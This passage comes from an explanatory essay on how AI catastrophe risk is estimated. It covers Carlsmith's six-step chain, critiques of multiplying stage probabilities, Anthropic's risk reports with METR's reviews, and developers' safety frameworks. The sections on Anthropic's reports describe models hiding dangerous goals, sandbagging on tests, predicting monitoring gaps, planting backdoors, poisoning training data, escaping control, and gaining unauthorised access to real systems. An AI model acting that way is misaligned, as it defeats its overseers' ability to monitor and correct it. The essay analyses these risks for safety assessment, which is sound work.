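A dozen reviewers gave their own estimates for some or all of the steps, and their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest was Thorstad's. He put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, which accounts for most of the difference between his total and Carlsmith's. Doubts about AI progress weren't the cause, since he gave feasibility 75%, higher than Carlsmith's figure. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failure, but his total was only 0.5% because he gave lower figures for the other three steps.

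The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same steps. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their median answers as of May 2023.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
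| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would be able to build APS systems, would want to, and would find safe ones much harder to make. If these first three steps hold, Carlsmith's figures give a 25% chance of catastrophe and theirs give 0.5%. The largest single difference is over disempowerment, where his figure is eight times theirs. The superforecasters' lower total therefore comes from the later steps, not from doubt that AI would become so capable, though the totals alone don't show this.

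Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had shared his 95% estimate for this step, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5%.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-range questions, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. But he accepted that their lower numbers were evidence against his own, reasoning that higher ones would have made him more confident.

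### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages Trump had to survive and given him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the case to introduce Yudkowsky's objection to this way of reasoning, which he calls "a doomed methodology" and thinks people should avoid altogether.

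Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his reasons. People find it hard to imagine that the early stages have happened and to revise their whole picture to match. They may treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the product even when each stage is almost certain. A forecaster who never goes above 90% would give ten near-certain stages a joint probability of at most 35%, and twenty at most 12%. A sceptic can therefore make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

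Failing to revise can produce a large error when the steps share a cause. Suppose six steps all depend on how careful companies and governments are. In a careless world each step is 90% likely, in a careful world each is 30% likely, and the two worlds are equally probable. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 4.7%. But the chance that all six steps happen is 53.1% in the careless world and 0.07% in the careful one, so the correct overall probability is the average of these two, 26.6%.

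Multiplication still gives the right answer if the forecaster conditions each step on the earlier ones. The first step is 60% likely. Once it has happened, the careless world is three times as probable as the careful one, which makes the next step 75% likely. The same reasoning makes the remaining steps 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% likely, and the product of all six is 26.6%. A forecaster who used 60% for every step would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost six.

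Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. Carlsmith suggests that a frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. In that case, a trillion dollars of damage might prevent humanity's disempowerment. On the other hand, damage on that scale would suggest that people had ignored smaller warnings. Anyone estimating the probability of the disempowerment step has to weigh both considerations, and could set it too high or too low.

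There is some evidence that multiplying estimates for each step gives a lower probability than asking about the whole scenario directly. When Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the whole scenario at once, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. Part of that gap could be an artefact, since the medians for separate steps needn't multiply to the median for the whole. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an overall estimate of 65%, but his answers for the six steps multiply to 44%. These gaps fit Yudkowsky's account, but they don't establish that the direct estimates were better, since a vivid story can make a long sequence of events feel more probable than it is.

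Carlsmith tried to check his answer by compressing the argument into three steps and giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He didn't think this was much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

Yudkowsky illustrated the fallacy with a chain that Kaufman had built for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones, and that he had no motive to add extra stages because he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He also argued that companies routinely predict sales by estimating how many potential customers get through each stage of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. That is good evidence for chains whose steps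 people can measure, but weaker evidence for Carlsmith's chain, because nobody has observed how often a trillion-dollar AI failure leads to human disempowerment.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, also defends splitting a forecast into stages, even though Silver was wrong about Trump. Presidential campaigns do have many hurdles, and anyone who ignored them would have overestimated earlier outsiders who led briefly, such as Herman Cain. But titotal warns that multiplying many uncertain estimates compounds their errors, so the result can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

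Soares, whose total of more than 77% was the highest among Carlsmith's reviewers, would rather apply the chain to survival, because he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, similarly argues that asking how people might avoid catastrophe, rather than how they might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, may bias everyone's risk estimates downwards. Their framing is as legitimate as Carlsmith's, but it is open to the same abuse. If survival needs six things and a cautious forecaster gives each of them 80%, survival comes out at 26% and doom at 74%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* similarly warns that listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. If a forecaster tries both framings and the totals don't add up to 100%,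 some of the estimates must be wrong.

### Uncertainty about each step

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used a version of Carlsmith's chain to argue that people worried about AI overestimate the danger. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. He dropped the 2070 deadline, separated deliberate misuse from loss of control, and asked respondents to assume that someone eventually invents AGI. Multiplying the typical answers to the six questions gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. When he asked for that probability directly, the typical answer was 23.2%.

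He then ran a simulation to represent uncertainty about the steps. Each of its 5,000 runs picked one person's answer to each question at random, usually mixing answers from several people, and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Low answers strongly affect the product because high ones cannot offset them. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

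Bates summarised the 5,000 products by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gave his headline figure of 1.6%. The ordinary average of the products was 9.65%. Because the simulation draws each answer independently, that average should be close to the product of the ordinary averages for each question, which Bates calculated as 9.7%. His 18.7% is higher because the typical answers behind it were geometric means of odds. Uncertainty about the steps therefore didn't lower the average risk, and the drop from nearly 10% to 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of summary.

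Several readers objected to that choice. If the simulated products are the risks in different worlds we might be living in, the overall probability is their ordinary average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether we live in a world with a 1% risk or one with a 49% risk. The chance of catastrophe is then 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Bates's results have the same problem. One in twenty of his simulated worlds has a risk of at least 50%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than his 1.6%.

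Bates answered that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasters' opinions, and that he cared more about the spread of results than about any average. He compared the situation to buying a house on a street where one electrician did dangerous work. The average fire risk is a poor guide for the owner, who should find out who wired the house and then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. Bates similarly wants funders to do more to find out whether the risk from AI is low or high.

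That advice is sensible, but Bates's simulation doesn't show that we probably live in a low-risk world. The spread comes from disagreement among 42 people, and a survey answer of 50% is ambiguous. It could mean that the outcome has even odds however much we learn, or that the step is either nearly certain or nearly impossible and the respondent can't tell which. His method treats both the same way.

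It also ignores correlation between the steps, as Bates acknowledges, because it mixes different people's answers. And it is sensitive to a few unusual respondents. When he removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the headline figure rose to around 7%. Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest for challenges to its views on AI.

### Using a chain, and what it leaves out

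A chain of steps can show which disagreements matter even if its total is doubtful. In Carlsmith's estimate, certainty that disempowerment would be a catastrophe would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while certainty of either alignment difficulty or disempowerment would raise it to 12.8%. Strong evidence that any one step won't happen would bring the total close to zero. On his numbers, research that could settle alignment difficulty or disempowerment is therefore worth more than further argument about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

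In Bates's survey, disempowerment was also the step on which self-described experts differed most from the whole group. The 14 experts put the chance that a misbehaving AGI would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group. Researchers can also gather evidence for each step separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as distinct claims, so evidence that a system has acquired the wrong goal isn't automatically evidence that it will try to gain power. AI developers use similar breakdowns when they assess their own models.

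An estimate built from a chain of steps covers only the scenario those steps describe. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because these could happen without all six steps. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release a dangerous one by accident. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also leaves out people using AI to seize power, and misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario but 35–40% for existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

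These additions are guesses about routes the forecaster has thought of. They can't correct for an unforeseen route, or for a mistake in how the chain represents the world. Bates notes, for instance, that his model assumes only one AGI is ever invented. If ten systems each had an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 15%.

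## How AI developers rate the risk of their own models

Outside forecasters have to guess at much of what happens inside an AI company, but its staff can examine training records, test unreleased models and read logs of what those models did at work. Since 2025, Anthropic has used this access to write risk reports, which rate the catastrophic risk its models pose and present the evidence for that rating. The ratings are given in phrases such as "very low" rather than as probabilities.

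The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for later obligations. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger, who later gave the figure of more than 10%, was one of the two internal reviewers. The outside reviewer was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and checks developers' safety claims. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the rating covered Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and future models within a specified scope.

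Anthropic kept nearly the same wording until August 2026.

| Report | Main models | Rating for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

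Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways its developer would reject. The harm these reports rate is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February calls it sabotage, meaning that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might falsify the results of safety research. The report says it gives priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance were otherwise 10%, an act that raised it by half would bring it to 15%. A 1% chance of such an act would then add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk.

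### From evidence to a rating

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 uses three claims to argue that the model does not have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.

The first claim is that Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Earlier models had been widely used without showing warning signs, and the training tasks seemed too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow", so it used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each training task for this danger from 0 to 100. No score was above 18, though the grader failed to run on a few tasks. The second claim is that an assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of dangerous goals. The assessment used simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use, outside testing and attempts to interpret the model's internal workings. The third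 claim is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment.

Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone, but concludes from all three that the chance of dangerous goals is very low. It doesn't give a formula, but the reasoning might go as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models trained this way would have dangerous goals, one in ten of those could hide them, and all the harmless models pass the assessment. Then 955 models pass, of which 5 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models could hide their goals, 25 of the 975 that pass would be dangerous, or about 2.6%, so how much a clean assessment reassures depends on how secure the third claim is.

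The report also argues that even if Opus 4.6 did misbehave, it is too limited at secret reasoning and complex long-term planning to do much harm under Anthropic's monitoring and security. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, explicitly separates whether the model would attempt something harmful from whether the attempt would succeed, since harm requires both.

Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of past models when it rated the risk of Mythos Preview, because this model was a larger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged these errors tolerable for a model this capable, but said the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

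### The August report's formula

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has the most formal argument in the series. It defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models after accounting for safeguards, and divides that harm into three types.

Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists, such as a model working around a restriction to finish a task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so testing ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type,

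risk = chance that it occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The report then argues that at least one factor in each product is small.

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
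| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |

These products cover eight routes to catastrophe, including neglecting safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and escaping to run outside the company's control. Anthropic also claims that these routes are representative enough and that deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk.

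The most important claim, which comes before all of these, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to watch and test them. Much of the remaining evidence is that Anthropic looked for bad behaviour and didn't find it, which means little if the models could have concealed it. The report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and lists underestimating covert capabilities as a possible error.

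In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim. He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at hiding their reasoning and actions. A model good at deception might recognise such a test and do badly on purpose. He finds some reassurance in Anthropic's attempts to read models' internal states, which don't depend on what a model discloses.

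Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned across most situations and Anthropic hadn't noticed, its monitoring would already have failed, so there would be less reason to expect monitoring to catch the harmful act. As with Carlsmith's chain of steps, the estimate has to be conditional on the earlier factors. A safeguard that works 90% of the time in general may work much less often when pervasive misalignment has already gone unnoticed.

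Anthropic's argument that repeated attempts would expose a model also depends on the model being unable to tell which acts are unmonitored. If monitoring caught a random quarter of harmful acts, a model that made ten attempts would have only a 6% chance of escaping notice every time (0.75<sup>10</sup>). A model that could identify the unmonitored acts would have a better chance. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring has gaps that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. When it asked its models to name the most important weaknesses, they missed these, which is reassuring only if they were answering honestly.

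METR also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes METR as questioning the risk report's method but affirming that the risk is low.

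### What "low" means, and why it replaced "very low"

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic raised its risk rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them.

Uncertainty alone can justify raising a risk estimate. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an argument that puts a risk at 0.01%, and thinks the risk is 1% if the argument is wrong. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the figure they think most likely. When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, most of the overall risk can come from the chance that the argument is wrong.

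Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case, the model was taking a test of hacking ability and had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

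A model that believes it is in a simulation may break into a system without wishing to harm real people, so the incidents are weaker evidence of dangerous goals than they first appear. They are stronger evidence about how well Anthropic notices trouble. The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. When Anthropic rated Opus 4.6's sabotage risk as very low, it didn't know that this early version had already broken into a real system. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice rare sabotage in its logs if it overlooked unintended internet access on that scale.

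The August report also retroactively raised Anthropic's February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The same section disclosed a long-standing gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. This gap existed when Anthropic made its February ratings. Such ratings depend on what the raters believe about their own safeguards as well as on how they judge the model.

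Anthropic doesn't say what probability "low" or "very low" stands for. Mowshowitz thinks the lack of a strict definition makes the final rating partly a matter of impression, and he is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". Anthropic also uses the terms loosely in its February summary, where it rates three of the four types of risk as some version of "very low" and the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, as "low", then describes the risks as low in every case.

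Two people could therefore accept Anthropic's rating while disagreeing greatly about the risk. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.01%. Most people would probably call both figures "very low", although one is thirty times the other. The phrase still allows comparisons within the series. Readers of the April report can tell that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than its earlier models, but not how much riskier.

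### METR's dispute over automated research

The February report also covered the risk that AI could speed up technical research enough to cause a catastrophe. Very fast progress might upset the balance of power between countries, or let misaligned AI systems develop technology that people couldn't control. Anthropic rated this risk "very low", mainly because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate the necessary research.

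In May 2026 METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Most of Anthropic's tests of research ability had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, so the case depended mainly on an internal survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, or could do so within three months with modest improvements to its tools.

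METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. In earlier research, METR had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all answered "no", that would be consistent with as many as about 17% of all staff answering "yes", at the 95% confidence level. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't show whether the staff were right.

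METR's other main objection was to the argument itself, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher might still greatly accelerate research. A team of people and AI systems might work much faster than people alone long before the AI could do the whole job, and much of the danger comes from that speed.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, it had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. The rating is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was about to cause a catastrophe, but METR's criticism is more useful for deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next report, because the next model might not be so clearly limited.

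The August report used more evidence on this question. In one new test, models had to identify the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 solved 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. But Axios quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

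In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much wider access to internal data and published in November, METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk was low. It disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, which is crossed when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed it. These two judgments are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold to give warning before the danger arrives.

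### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

OpenAI makes its most important safety decisions differently, using its Preparedness Framework, a policy that describes levels of dangerous ability and the precautions each one requires. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. In the framework, "critical" roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

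This rule lets a company act without stating a probability. Staff who think there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold can agree on precautions with colleagues who think the chance is 40%, because none of them can rule it out. The rule also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, since the precautions stay in place if a test is too weak to settle the question. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it was treating the model as its first at the critical level, so its caution in August proved reasonable.

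Nobody can rule out a danger with complete certainty, so a company that took "rule out" literally would have to apply the strictest precautions to every model. OpenAI must therefore treat a danger as ruled out once its probability falls below some threshold. Outsiders can't tell from the wording whether that threshold is one in a thousand, which would make the rule very cautious, or one in five, which would make it fairly permissive.

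In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model would do so.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also starts from levels of ability. It sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards, and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches them. Under the September 2025 version, external release of a model that has reached one of these levels requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The framework doesn't give a numerical probability that would count as manageable.

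The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) calls for more explicit estimates. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. However, these estimates can be in words, such as a score of "moderate" or a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". They can also be numerical, such as a table that combines a range of percentages with a range of financial losses. A rating much like Anthropic's could therefore comply if it addressed both probability and severity.

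### Attempts to attach numbers

Some researchers have tried to express confidence in numbers instead of words. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case usually ends with an unqualified claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk, although nobody can be certain of it. They tried to work out how much confidence the final claim deserves, using a safety case which argues that a model isn't capable enough to give serious help with cyberattacks.

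They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that lays out a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, with more specific claims below, down to those that rest directly on evidence. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or might not support the one above it. For example, the model might do better with better instructions, or a test problem might be easier than a real attack. The reviewers answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt.

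Someone then has to estimate the probability of each of the lowest claims. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts in a simulated Delphi method. They hoped this would make the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect than a human panel's. Agreement among the models does not show that their estimates are accurate.

The assessor must then combine the doubts about the lower claims to find how much doubt remains about the main claim. If the main claim needs ten lower claims to be true and each has a 95% probability, the main claim has a probability of 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, provided that the ten are independent. Without that assumption, a cautious assessor can add the ten 5% doubts, which gives at least 50% confidence in the main claim however the errors are related. Both results are far below what most people would want from a safety case, even though each lower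 claim looked well supported. To have 99% confidence by adding doubts, the assessor would need an average doubt of only 0.1% per claim, which evidence about AI models rarely supports.

The trial found that putting numbers on confidence was difficult, but that trying could improve the safety case by showing where the argument was weak. The paper also proposes ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Its results support using numbers to guide work on the safety case more than they support trusting the final figure.

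*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the French non-profit SaferAI and collaborators, presents nine models for estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million a year.

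The researchers asked human experts and simulated experts how a given score on a cybersecurity test would change each number in their risk model. They then ran many simulations with values drawn from the range of answers to produce a distribution of possible harm. A developer can then see which number matters most and compare it with real attacks. This approach suits cybercrime because there are victims, losses and past attacks to count. Nobody has comparable records of an AI system sabotaging safety research and causing a catastrophe years later, so a similar model of that risk would rest almost entirely on judgement.

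### The confidence the frameworks require

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that developers' safety policies imply more confidence than anyone should have. A company that may proceed whenever its tests show no unacceptable danger is relying on those tests to reveal any such danger. They say this is justified only if the company has thought of all the important threats, its test tasks are good substitutes for the real ones, and its testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, and that regulators should stop development when a company fails to justify them, even if no test has found a danger.

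Anthropic claims in its August report that its eight routes to catastrophe are sufficient. This claim is open to criticism because a list of foreseen dangers can't show how many unforeseen ones remain. Mowshowitz argues that good defences on the eight routes would be evidence about other routes only if Anthropic had not designed its defences with those eight in mind. In the report's limitations section, Anthropic acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

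MIRI's argument is weaker when a model clearly can't do the harmful task. A developer can conclude that a chess program won't take over a government without listing every possible threat. METR reasoned similarly when it accepted the February rating for automated research, because Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough. The argument becomes stronger as models improve and developers have to rely on safeguards, or on the belief that a capable model won't try to do harm.

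The case for verbal ratings starts from the same lack of knowledge. On automated research, Anthropic says in the August report that the probabilities are hard to assess and that it has no consensus on a likelihood. A single percentage would hide that disagreement and look more exact than the evidence allows. People might also repeat it without its conditions, as they did with Hubinger's 10%. And if every plausible estimate is low enough to allow a release, or high enough to prevent one, the staff can agree on what to do without settling on a number.

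A range would address much of this, however. "Between 0.01% and 1%" admits uncertainty at least as clearly as "very low" does, and it lets later readers tell whether the company's estimate has changed. A company that can't agree on a number could publish its staff's separate estimates. Verbal ratings also make it easier for a company to lower its standards without noticing, because "low" can come to cover a larger risk each year.

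### "Low" now and 25% in the future

Anthropic rates the misalignment risk from its models as low, while Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%. Both can be true because they are estimates of different risks.

The August rating covers only harm from misalignment in models that existed by 15 July 2026, and it assumes the safeguards Anthropic had at the time. Amodei's figure concerns the future of AI as a whole, including future models, other companies' models and misuse. Anthropic intends its ratings to describe both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Neither is a forecast of what the industry will do over the next ten years.

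A small current risk can be consistent with a large total risk even without a sudden disaster. Suppose the risk is 0.1% in the next six months and doubles every six months after that. Over four years, the total risk is about 23%. For most of the first year, a developer could honestly describe the risk from current models as low while expecting a high chance of catastrophe within four years.

Anthropic doesn't extend its ratings to later models. The *Sabotage Risk Report* warns that its argument from experience can't show that all future models will be safe, because it applies only to models similar to one already in use. The *Alignment Risk Update* says the company will have to improve its safeguards faster to keep the risk low, though it thinks it can. Hubinger could accept a "very low" rating for the models of 2025 while expecting much greater danger from their successors.

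The risk from current models overlaps with the risk from future ones, because current models help to build their successors. Four of the eight routes in the August report involve current models undermining safety research, leaving backdoors for later models or poisoning their training data. If this led to a catastrophe, it would fall within Amodei's 25% estimate, even though it began with models that Anthropic had rated as low risk.

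## Whether the estimates can be tested

Anthropic's "low" rating for its current models, Amodei's 25% for the future of AI, and almost every other estimate in the surveys are consistent with the facts so far. Forecasters normally settle such disagreements by waiting and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This works badly for AI catastrophe, partly because the deadlines are decades away and partly because rare events provide very little evidence about who was right.

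### How slowly rare events separate forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of comparable events a 1% chance, and another gives each a 10% chance. Each time an event fails to happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1, because the first gave that result a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%. After n such results the ratio is 1.1<sup>n</sup>, so it takes 32 of them to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A single event that does happen favours the second by 10 to 1, which cancels about 24 of the non-events.

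In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only if 113 comparable events all failed to happen. Advanced AI will arrive only once, so if it has not caused extinction by 2100, someone who began undecided between the two medians should be 50.7% confident in the lower one.

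Proper scoring rules don't remove the difficulty of testing forecasts of rare events. If the true rate of some kind of event is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who always says 1%. Over 1,000 questions, the expected difference adds up to 0.1, which is less than the penalty of 0.25 for a single forecast of 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty, but only once an event happens, and there is a 37% chance that no event will happen in the first 100 questions.

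Overestimates of rare events are also hard to detect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one had the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

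Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in their skill does, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for their answers to differ. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, with only about 1,000 of them involving rare events. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If someone says 1% for events whose true rate is one in a million, about 300 non-events are enough for the evidence to favor an accurate forecaster by 20 to 1.

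A forecasting platform could detect a general habit of exaggerating small probabilities by asking 300 questions about unlikely events. Those questions couldn't all be about separate AI catastrophes, so the record would show how a forecaster handles rare events in general, and that skill might not extend to AI.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test, because they can be scored only if people survive. The lowest forecast will then score best, even if higher ones were reasonable.

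### The tournament's first results

The main question can't be scored for decades, so researchers have looked at how the same people do on related questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts from 2022 with the outcomes of the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025.

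Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
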